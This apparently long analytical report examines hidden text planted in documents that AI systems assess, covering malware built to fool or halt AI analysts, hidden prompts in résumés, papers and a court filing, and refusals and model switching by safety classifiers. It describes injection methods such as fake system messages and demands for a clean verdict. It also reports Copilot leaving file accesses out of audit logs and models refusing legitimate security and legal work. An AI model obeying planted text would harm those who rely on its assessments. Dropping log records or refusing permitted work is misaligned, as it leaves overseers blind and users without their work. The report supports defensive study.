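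Providers could let developers run their tests through a setting in the API request, which only the operator can change, instead of a string that works inside documents. One of Aphyr's readers predicted something like this. The program that fetches pages could handle a site's opt-out by recording that the owner had declined, and an assessor with a right to read the material could continue. A provider could also keep a stop string secret and use it only on its own machines, but this wouldn't help site owners, and a leak would recreate the original problem.

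None of these options lets bloggers stop Claude whether or not the person using it agrees, as they briefly could. But the case against a public stop string is much stronger for document assessment, because the people with the most reason to plant one are those whose documents most need checking.

### An early sample that asked for a clean verdict

Malware analysts were among the first professionals to encounter planted text in the files they assess. They increasingly use language models for triage, a quick first check of which suspicious files need attention. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products at once. The program contained instructions in English for any AI reading it to ignore its other instructions and reply with a fixed statement that it had found no malware.

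Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. Check Point's shorter account, *AI Evasion* (2025), adds that the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and noted the attempted prompt injection.

The planted text was meant to cause a false judgement, not to prevent one, and the attempt was half-hearted. The program looked unfinished: it set up resources that it never used and printed stolen data to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research could only speculate about the motive, which might have been practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. Two models resisted the passage, but it was clumsy, so their resistance is little evidence of how models would handle better ones. The sample matters mostly for historical reasons, because Check Point believes it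 is the first documented malware to contain a message for an AI analyst.

### Hades and its text about weapons

A year later, attackers were using planted text in a real campaign. In June 2026 the security company Socket reported Hades, a branch of the Shai-Hulud campaign, in PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) lists 37 infected files across 19 packages in the first group. A second group included established biology research tools. According to SC Media, the credential-stealing JavaScript file in the later packages began with text about making biological and nuclear weapons, and Socket's researchers thought this text was probably meant to make an AI refuse to analyse the file.

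The text is inside a code comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so it can affect only the people and models that read the code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's description of the comment as a mixture of fake system instructions and content that safety policies forbid. Socket expected the comment to cause refusals, confusion or a premature judgement in weak pipelines. It also noted that the comment does not affect older methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does.

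StepSecurity (2026) reads the text differently, as instructions for the model to ignore the code that follows, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. The Hacker News and Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) repeat this reading. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes instructions telling the AI that it is running without safety guidelines.

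These accounts may all be accurate. A single block could contain both false instructions and forbidden subjects, and the companies may have read different text, since Zscaler lists two variants of the file. An operator checking whether the attack succeeded should therefore look for both infected packages that the scanner passed, in case the text asked for a clean verdict, and packages with no result, in case it provoked a refusal.

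Either reading leaves little doubt about intent, since the comment has no other plausible purpose. The evidence that such text works is much weaker. Zscaler warns that a refusal could end in "no verdict, treated as a pass", but names no scanner that behaved this way. SC Media reports that the recent attacks affected 473 package files between 1 June and Socket's report. That figure measures how far the malware spread, and most of those files may have contained no planted text.

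Catching Hades also doesn't prove that the trick fails, because a package that slipped past every scanner would not be in any of these reports. The discoveries do show that planted text cannot influence some kinds of checks. In a related attack, reported by The Hacker News, someone tried twice to add a Shai-Hulud variant to a popular AI coding project. Both attempts failed the project's automatic checks because a code formatter rejected the layout of the malicious file.

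### One file tested across several products

JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, came closest to measuring the effect of planted text. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) studied a malicious file from the same wave of Shai-Hulud attacks. This one came from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, and opened with a passage that resembled classified documents about weapon systems. Unlike the text StepSecurity describes, the passage contained no request for a safe verdict.

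JFrog gave this file to several models through chat products, an API, the coding agent Claude Code, and a local machine. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every mode tested. Gemini's chat product identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the hidden malicious code.

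Cohen attributes the difference to the filters rather than to the models' ability. Gemini models succeeded in one setting and returned nothing in the other, which supports this explanation, although the chat product and the API may have run different versions. Given Google's default settings, a filter that customers can't adjust may have caused the block.

In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to give the right answer. Cohen describes watching responses in which the model noted the suspicious code, the attempt to disguise it and the planted passage. The filter was then triggered, and a refusal replaced everything the model had written.

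This can happen because the model and the safety classifier do different jobs. The model examines the evidence to judge whether the file is dangerous. The classifier checks only for forbidden subjects, so it may fail to distinguish a request for help with weapons from a security report on a file that contains such a request. Quoting the planted passage as evidence could make the problem worse, because it puts the forbidden subject into the model's own output. Once the classifier is triggered, it ends the response before the model can revise it.

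An API customer may already have received part of the analysis when the model's output stops. Anthropic advises discarding partial output, which is sensible for a chat product but awkward for a malware scanner, because the scanner would delete a correct finding and keep only the stop reason.

Cohen argues that a filter evaluates the whole input, so the passage would also stop a scanner that submits the file in one piece if it were at the end. Putting it at the top works better against agents that read a file in sections, because it can stop them before they reach any code.

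Unlike most other reports, JFrog's test shows an effect on real products, but it covers only one file. Cohen also expects the results to change as providers adjust their filters, so they are a poor basis for a buyer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT in late 2026. JFrog tested the models rather than a working scanner. A scanner built on Claude that held every refused package for human review would have lost some time but let nothing through.

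### False system messages in macOS.Gaslight

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported a different method in a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data, which it calls macOS.Gaslight. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text in all. The messages describe expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some falsely warn of security flaws. Their formatting imitates the markers that triage software might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is analyzing.

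SentinelLABS concludes that the messages are meant to make an AI agent doubt its own session, so that it abandons the analysis, cuts it short or refuses to continue. The method resembles one that Ye and colleagues tested, in which text succeeds by looking like it comes from a trusted source. The messages don't need to mention a forbidden subject, so nothing in them would obviously trigger a safety classifier. If the method worked, the model might write that a technical fault prevented it from finishing, and a pipeline that checked only stop reasons would miss this. An operator who read the model's message might believe it and look for a real fault, such as a full disk.

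SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reports no test of the messages against any model, so it is unknown whether they work. The researchers have high confidence that the program belongs to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea, which would make its author a considerably more serious attacker than whoever wrote Check Point's sample. But a capable attacker can still include a trick that fails, especially if it adds only a few kilobytes to the program.

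This sample also complicates Socket's reassurance about older methods. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the service's pattern-based scanners detected it. Apple's built-in protection did, but its rule matched only that exact file and would have missed a slightly altered copy. For a new program of this kind, an AI analyst might be the first tool to notice a problem, so stopping the AI would matter more.

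### Copilot's missing log entries

The intent behind most of the malware is clear, but its effect is uncertain. In a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search and summarise a company's files, there is good evidence of the effect on the record, but nobody has shown that anyone exploited it. That case also involved a user's request rather than text planted in a document.

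*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security training company Pistachio, is a first-hand account by Zack Korman, whom heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) identifies as the chief technology officer of a software start-up. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, their company's audit log recorded that Copilot had opened it. On 4 July 2025, Korman found that if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file, it still gave the summary, but the log did not show the access. This worked on any file, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read documents without leaving the usual trace.

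The accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes an empty log, and heise online describes an empty log entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), an article on Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for Microsoft administrators, describes an event that lacked the file's name. In all three accounts, an auditor could not have told from the log which file Copilot had read.

Korman's report is credible. According to an update to his post, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. Microsoft also changed the product in response and, by Korman's account, rated the flaw "important". After the fix, a writer at Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files used. This test confirms that the repair worked, but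 not that the original fault existed. The news coverage adds little independent support, since heise online relies on Korman's discovery. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that no one reported direct harm.

Microsoft's handling of the report is more contentious. Korman noticed the behaviour changing on 10 July, while Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft later scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw, because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman concedes that withholding a CVE was consistent with Microsoft's policy for flaws rated below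 "critical", but objects to the policy and to customers not being told.

Customers had a stake in knowing about the flaw, because the fix corrected new log entries but left old ones incomplete, and some organisations rely on these logs to meet legal duties, such as those under the American health privacy law HIPAA. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system logs Copilot activity automatically and organisations with auditing enabled need take no extra steps, so few would have thought to test it.

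A request about the answer also changed the log, which suggests that Copilot's record of the files it had read depended partly on the references it gave the user. If a document assessment pipeline also builds its evidence file from the sources the model cites, planted text could keep evidence out of that file by getting the model to cite nothing. No one appears to have tested whether text inside a document could have caused the gap in Copilot's log. Korman came across the problem while trying to generate log entries to test one of Pistachio's products, so ordinary requests had probably left gaps in other companies' logs too.

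## How often real documents carry hidden text for AI readers

To measure how common planted text is, someone has to search a large collection of real submissions, but most organisations keep theirs private. The best figures come from hiring, because hireEZ, a recruitment software company, let academic researchers search its files.

### About one résumé in a hundred

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from which hireEZ had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants with jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases employers use to store and sort applications, and go back to July 2019. Their software flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and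 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%).

Their main detector starts with fixed rules that look for four signs of concealment in a PDF:

- Font size: the type is smaller than about 4 points.
- Colour: the text nearly matches its background. The detector treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates and flags text less than 15 units from the background. White on white scores 0, and black on white about 442.
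- Pixel variance: the brightness of the pixels in the area hardly varies (a standard deviation below 3.0), so the text blends in.
- Ink density: fewer than 1.5% of the pixels differ from the background, although the file contains text there.

About 2% of résumés trigger a rule. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether each one is an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

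A second detector turns each page into an image and gives the images and the extracted text to a model that can read both. The model looks for words that are in the file but not visible on the page. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers, but it took 25 seconds per résumé, against 1.35 for the first detector, and cost over a hundred times as much. It also sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden. The researchers therefore used the rule-based detector for the full count.

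### How many of the 2,030 are genuine

To estimate the error rate, Zhang and colleagues took 62,029 résumés from the matching product, all with results from both detectors, and checked some by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Genuine | Estimated genuine in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
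| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | Unknown |

The rule-based detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 of these résumés, of which about 683 were genuine. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 683/793, or 86.1%. Applied to the full count, this gives

2,030 × 0.861 ≈ 1,748

genuine cases and about 282 false alarms, which lowers the overall rate from 1.03% to 0.89%. The calculation assumes that the detector is equally precise on the tracking-system résumés, which the hand check did not cover.

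Zhang and colleagues call their rate of about 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases, but their check doesn't establish that. Among the 62,029 résumés, the two detectors together found about 724 genuine cases, fewer than the 793 that the rule-based detector flagged. For 793 to be an underestimate, at least 70 more genuine cases would have to be among the résumés that neither detector flagged, or about one in 880. A hand check of 100 of those résumés would miss cases that rare about nine times out of ten. The same check is compatible with up to 3% of them, or some 1,800, being genuine cases. So "around 1%" is a fair summary of what the detectors found, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

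All the résumés also come from one company, which uses both detectors in its own products and employs one of the authors. The similar rates in the two collections are reassuring, but they are no substitute for data from a second company.

### Mostly keywords, seldom commands

Most of the hidden text was professional content rather than instructions. This was true of 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. The content was most often a list of skills, and sometimes work experience, a certificate, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. It isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model doesn't have to mistake it for an instruction. A keyword search would pick it up just as well, and applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before employers commonly screened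 résumés with language models.

The remaining percentages come to about 139 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,400. This figure is more relevant to anyone worried about documents that contain instructions for a model.

The mix also explains why ordinary injection detectors did badly on résumés. The researchers tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text. A hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one, so a tool that checks only the extracted text has little basis for telling them apart.

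The rate has fallen in both datasets, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the tracking-system data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of résumés with hidden text there kept growing because more people applied. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the decline, but they didn't test either idea.

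They also did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone, because their data contain no hiring decisions. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested this with invented applicants for an IT support job. When ten equally qualified candidates competed and one résumé included a sentence of self-praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by 4.2 places on average. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, moved the candidate up by only 0.6 places, or 2.4 if the sentence told it how to rank the applicants. With DeepSeek, the advantage disappeared once about 80% of the applicants included such a sentence. If only 1% of real applicants hide text, an applicant who does will usually be the only one in a pool of ten, which is when the trick works best.

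### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Scientists have also hidden text for each other's AI tools to read, and the evidence of their intent is clearer. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed yet. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

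Lin's count of 18 includes only what a web search could find, and Lin does not present it as a rate. Authors can hide a prompt in the version they submit to a conference, which the public can't see, and remove it before they publish. The search would find only prompts that authors forgot or didn't bother to remove.

Some authors defended the prompts as traps for lazy reviewers who let an AI do their work. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. Lin's argument seems right, although the near-identical wording across papers suggests that many authors copied the idea without thinking hard about it.

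The prompts may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took one that authors had used and added it to two papers. The average score from an AI reviewer rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. These scores were already high, so there was little room for improvement. But Lin cites earlier experiments in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

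Résumés and theses contain similar requests. While testing a detector for hidden prompts, Murray (*PhantomLint*, 2025) found many résumés with hidden instructions, almost all of which asked the model to recommend hiring the candidate or made a similar request.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of hidden prompts among the papers it had accepted for 2025. ICML's *Publication Ethics* classes a hidden prompt that seeks a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use AI. It compares inserting one to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept bribes. The organisers let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to insert any text intended to manipulate a language model, which would include text meant to stop one. The organisers may reject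 all of an author's submissions, even if that author didn't know about the prompt.

ICML's organisers then used the same technique. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they added an invisible instruction to every submitted PDF, telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the odds of any given pair were below one in ten billion. The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that invisible text in a PDF can influence current models, though asking for two harmless phrases is very different from asking for a better score or a refusal.

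It also complicates any future count, because hidden text in a paper may not have come from its author. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, began using hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that reviewer Sören Auer converted a paper to a Word document, saw the prompt, blamed the authors and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them online. A company that adds hidden markers to the documents it receives could similarly blame its suppliers for them.

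### The Connecticut court filing

In August 2026, Judge Walter Spader punished Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, for planting tiny white text in his motions. The text told any AI reading them to agree with the plaintiff and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Spader noticed odd white space while reviewing the filings on paper. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) say they believe this is the first American decision of its kind.

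*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems because some orders consisted of only the word "DENIED", with no sign that anyone had read the motions. The judge didn't believe this, partly because the hidden messages continued after the court had warned against them, including one on the morning of the hearing. Elliott called the later messages a joke.

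The text had no effect on any ruling, since the court does not use AI to review filings. The judge objected to the attempt to mislead any tool a reader might use, including the opposing lawyers' tools. Connecticut's court rule on AI didn't cover the conduct, because it requires people to verify AI output and doesn't address what they give an AI as input. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

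The penalty was mild. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically, but the lawsuit continues. The paper requirement also happens to be a technical defence, because printing and rescanning a page removes white text, though not an instruction in ordinary black type.

### Who counts text meant to stop an assessment?

Nearly all the planted text in these résumés, papers and filings seeks a favourable verdict. Nobody appears to have published a count of submitted documents whose text was meant to stop an assessment. The closest figures are for web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, supplemented by two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injected prompts. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt or degrade the AI reader, compared with 1,521 aimed at improving someone's reputation, of which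 just 48 promoted a job candidate. (A prompt could belong to more than one class.)

Most of the disruptive prompts request junk output, such as random numbers. But one template, with 1,181 copies on only five hosts, instructs the model to end with an error. Another, with 1,023 copies on 1,018 hosts, instructs it to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. A model that followed either instruction could leave an assessment pipeline without a usable answer. When the researchers tested 13 models on summarising web pages, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

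Other surveys of the web mention content that stops AI readers but give no numbers for it. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, lists text written to trigger safety filters so that an assistant refuses to process a page. Google found a site that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

These results don't carry over to submitted documents, because the incentives differ. A site owner who dislikes AI readers benefits when one fails, but a job applicant normally needs the assessment to finish. Stopping it helps only applicants who expect to fail or whose assessor lets unfinished documents through. Those conditions fit malware better than most résumés, and the clearest attempts to stop an AI reader have appeared in malware.

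The numbers for submitted documents may also be low because of how people searched. Lin searched for phrases such as demands for a positive review, and would have missed a paper that told an AI to stop. The résumé detectors check for concealed text, so they would miss a trigger in plain black type. Khodayari and colleagues started from 3,963 known injection phrases, and a passage on a forbidden subject may contain none of them.

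A document that stops AI readers could also stop the software that counts such documents. Suppose an applicant hides a paragraph about weapons in a résumé, in white type. The visual rules flag the paragraph and pass it to a language model, which might refuse to classify it. If the program then treats the missing answer as "benign", it leaves the résumé out of the count.

The page-comparison detector had a similar problem, for innocent reasons. Zhang and colleagues excluded 21,248 of the matching product's 83,277 résumés from their validation because those résumés never received valid results from both detectors. They attribute the failures mainly to timeouts, mostly on unusually long files, such as those over 20 pages. A quarter of all résumés are unlikely to be that long, so there may have been other causes. A document written to exhaust or stop an AI reader would have been excluded too.

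## Ordinary documents that stop an assessment by accident

A document can stop an AI reader even when nobody has planted anything in it. A penetration test report, in which hired testers describe how they broke into a company's systems, reads much like a request for help breaking in. Medical records mention lethal doses, criminal judgments describe rape and murder, and virology papers explain how viruses infect cells. Models and safety classifiers learn what to refuse from examples of forbidden requests, and these documents resemble those examples. A long quotation can also trigger a check for copied text, and filters for prompt injection also cause false alarms.

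Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers on the company's most capable public models review everything the models read, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The classifiers cover offensive hacking techniques and much of virology, toxicology and drug design.

### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

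The most detailed figures on refused security work come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The event is sanctioned, so every prompt was a legitimate request. The prompts went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024. Software searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and found 291 refusals, including answers that deflected the question or left out usable detail.

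| Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |
| With an attack word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
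| Without an attack word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With an attack word and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With an attack word only | 28.7% |

The prompts with and without attack words often concerned different tasks, so the words may not explain the whole gap, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets as equivalent in meaning. Attack words were also rare. Based on the published rates, about 118 prompts contained one, and these prompts led to about 36 of the 291 refusals. The other 255 or so refusals involved none of the eleven words on the researchers' list, so deleting alarming words would have prevented few of them.

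A second analysis supports this. The researchers trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a program using a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning identified the refused one about 83% of the time. A program using only attack words and statements of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to react to a prompt's overall similarity to harmful requests.

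Oddly, models refused students more often when the students said they were on the defending team or that the work was for a competition. Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The statement may signal that the request is sensitive, or it may resemble the false claims people use to talk a model out of its rules. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting prompts that models had already refused. If they reran only those, the rate could not have risen, and some prompts might have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. The 50% figure comes from about ten prompts, of which models refused five.

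The automatic count is also rough. In a check of 200 answers, it labelled half as refusals, whereas three human readers labelled 35%. The level of agreement implies that about 35 of the 100 answers it flagged were not refusals, and that about 5 of the 100 it did not flag were. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds, but most answers in the full set were unflagged, so the missed refusals could roughly cancel the false ones and leave the total near 12%. The rates for particular tasks are less reliable, because the search phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a good answer about malware might contain.

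These were also users' requests to old models, and a pipeline that asks for an assessment of a report may meet fewer refusals. But an automated system may simply fail when a model refuses, whereas a student can rephrase the question. Campbell and colleagues warn that stating in the prompt that such a system has authority to analyse threats might make refusals more likely.

### Crime evidence

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with court documents in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. Many courts want to keep case files on their own machines, which pushes them towards small models. The researchers divided the statements of fact from 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked four small models to extract the key information in English, French and German. In half of the runs, they told the models that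 the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court, using wording adapted from a real court's prompts.

With that statement, refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French, and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Refusals by Apertus rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 had refusal rates of at most 0.5% in every language, with or without the statement. A court could avoid most of the problem by choosing a different model, provided it tests candidate models on its own kind of material in every language it uses. The models ran locally, without a provider's filter, so the refusals came from the models themselves and would not carry a refusal stop reason.

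Llama models also did badly with interviews about gun violence. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to label themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other community firearm violence. The paper reports that the models' safety guardrails led to substantial "narrative erasure", meaning the analysis lost parts of what the men said. One of the two models was again Llama 3.1 8B, so the two studies partly test the same model.

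A model can also answer and still damage the evidence. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which examines police use of language models, warns that safeguards may remove offensive language from a text. If they remove a suspect's threat from a witness statement, a check for refusals will not detect the omission. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

### One judge declined a quarter of the items

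Many pipelines use a model as a judge, giving it a text and a question and asking for a short verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 such judges give the same verdict when the question is reworded. They withdrew their first version, from April 2026, after reviewers found serious flaws, including a layout that always put the correct answer first. The figures here come from the rebuilt benchmark.

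One task asked the judge which of two passages was more relevant to a search topic about COVID-19. On identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of these calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. None of the three declined any calls in the other tasks, which were not medical. The declined calls returned the provider's refusal marker with empty content, which suggests that a safety classifier was responsible. In October 2025, Anthropic was already advising developers who met frequent refusals from Sonnet 4.5 to try Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions.

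The providers of the other 22 judges flagged no refusals. A refusal written in ordinary prose would have counted as malformed output, so some refusals may have been missed. Bellibatlu and colleagues also count Google's `RECITATION` stop, which a long quotation might trigger, as a refusal. Their two Gemini judges never produced it, but those judges only had to answer with a word, a letter or a digit. No one has measured how often an assessor that quotes its evidence would trigger that stop.

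Of 1,000 calls to Sonnet, 583 produced verdicts, 249 produced refusals and 168 produced answers in an unusable format. A program that counted the refusals as format errors would report a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls Sonnet attempted, the rate was 22.4%, which is still high. A clearer instruction might fix the format errors, but the refusals probably need another model or a human reader. The researchers write that a pipeline that makes this mistake reports "a clean evaluation over a corpus it partly refused to read".

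### What the missing verdicts could change

Suppose a company has a model assess 100 supplier papers. The model declines to assess 25 and passes 60 of the other 75. The company's dashboard might report a pass rate of 80% (60/75), but that rate covers only the papers the model assessed.

If a faulty server had dropped every fourth paper regardless of its contents, the remaining 75 would probably resemble the whole set, and 80% would be a fair estimate. Statisticians say that data are missing not at random when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. That would be the case here if papers that deserve to fail were more likely to trigger a refusal than those that deserve to pass. For example, a supplier that describes a recent break-in in detail might be more likely both to fail and to set off a classifier. The bias could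 also run the other way, since a supplier that commissions thorough security tests has more attack code to quote.

The company can avoid guessing by calculating worst-case bounds. If all 25 declined papers deserve to fail, the overall pass rate is 60/100, or 60%. If all 25 deserve to pass, it is 85/100, or 85%. In general, with n papers, a passes and m refusals, the true rate lies between

a/n and (a + m)/n

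assuming that the verdicts the model did give are right. The distance between the bounds is m/n, the share of refusals. Assessing more papers doesn't narrow them unless the refusal rate falls. With 10,000 papers and the same proportions, the bounds would still be 60% and 85%.

Having people read the declined papers narrows the range of possible pass rates. If someone reads 10 of the 25 declined papers and passes 4, there are 64 known passes and 15 unread papers. The pass rate then lies between 64% and 79%, which rules out the dashboard's 80%.

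Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the same method to Sonnet's consistency on the medical task, meaning how often it gave the same verdict under two wordings. Refusals left 130 of 500 pairs unresolved, so the score could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. The researchers also compared the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. This comparison is fairer, but it cannot show what Sonnet would have decided about the items it declined. Changing the wording can itself affect whether a judge answers, so leaving out refusals removes part of what the test was meant to measure.

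### When a weaker model takes over

Some providers now divert a flagged request to another model, so that the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests that classifiers flagged as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the diverted requests were harmless. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similarly rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

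Diversion accidentally misroutes documents in an assessment pipeline. A document's subject determines which model assesses it, and the documents that need the most technical skill may go to the less capable model. The company may also have tested its pipeline only on the stronger model. A diverted assessment is still usually better than none, as Anthropic argues for users in general. Diversion matters more when the company ranks documents against each other, because the only difference between two suppliers may be which model assessed their documents.

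Customers of Anthropic's API get diversion only if they ask for it, and otherwise receive the refusal. With diversion on, the reply names the model that answered and includes a marker where the switch took place. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model. Those turns carry no marker, because no model refused them. In the earlier example of 20 papers in one conversation, a trigger in the fifth paper could leave the weaker model judging papers 5 to 20, with a marker only on the fifth. To find the other papers the weaker model judged, an operator has to log the model name in every reply.

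The user needs to know about the switch to allow for it. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for Fable 5 safeguards that altered answers without notice when they detected signs of an attempt to copy the model. Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic made the safeguards visible.

Diverting prompts to another model can spoil a test even when the switch is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had the same problem with its own benchmarks, and a note in its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that blocked tasks scored zero on some tests, while an Opus model completed them on others. Scoring every blocked task as zero gives the lower of the two worst-case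 bounds, while counting Opus's answers gives a score for a mixture of models.

Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. It reports about 85% fewer biology diversions after an August 2026 update, and says the cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. Nobody has published a rate for document assessment. Anthropic still tells users to expect frequent diversion on cybersecurity work, so the average over all users would be a poor guide for a company that reads mostly security reports.

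### Who bears the cost

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a recruiter's model refuses to assess 20% of résumés from security specialists and 1% of the rest, and a person reads each refused résumé two weeks later. One in five specialists then waits an extra two weeks, compared with one in a hundred other applicants, although no one intended to treat them differently. If the software records a refusal as a rejection, those specialists lose their chance at the job.

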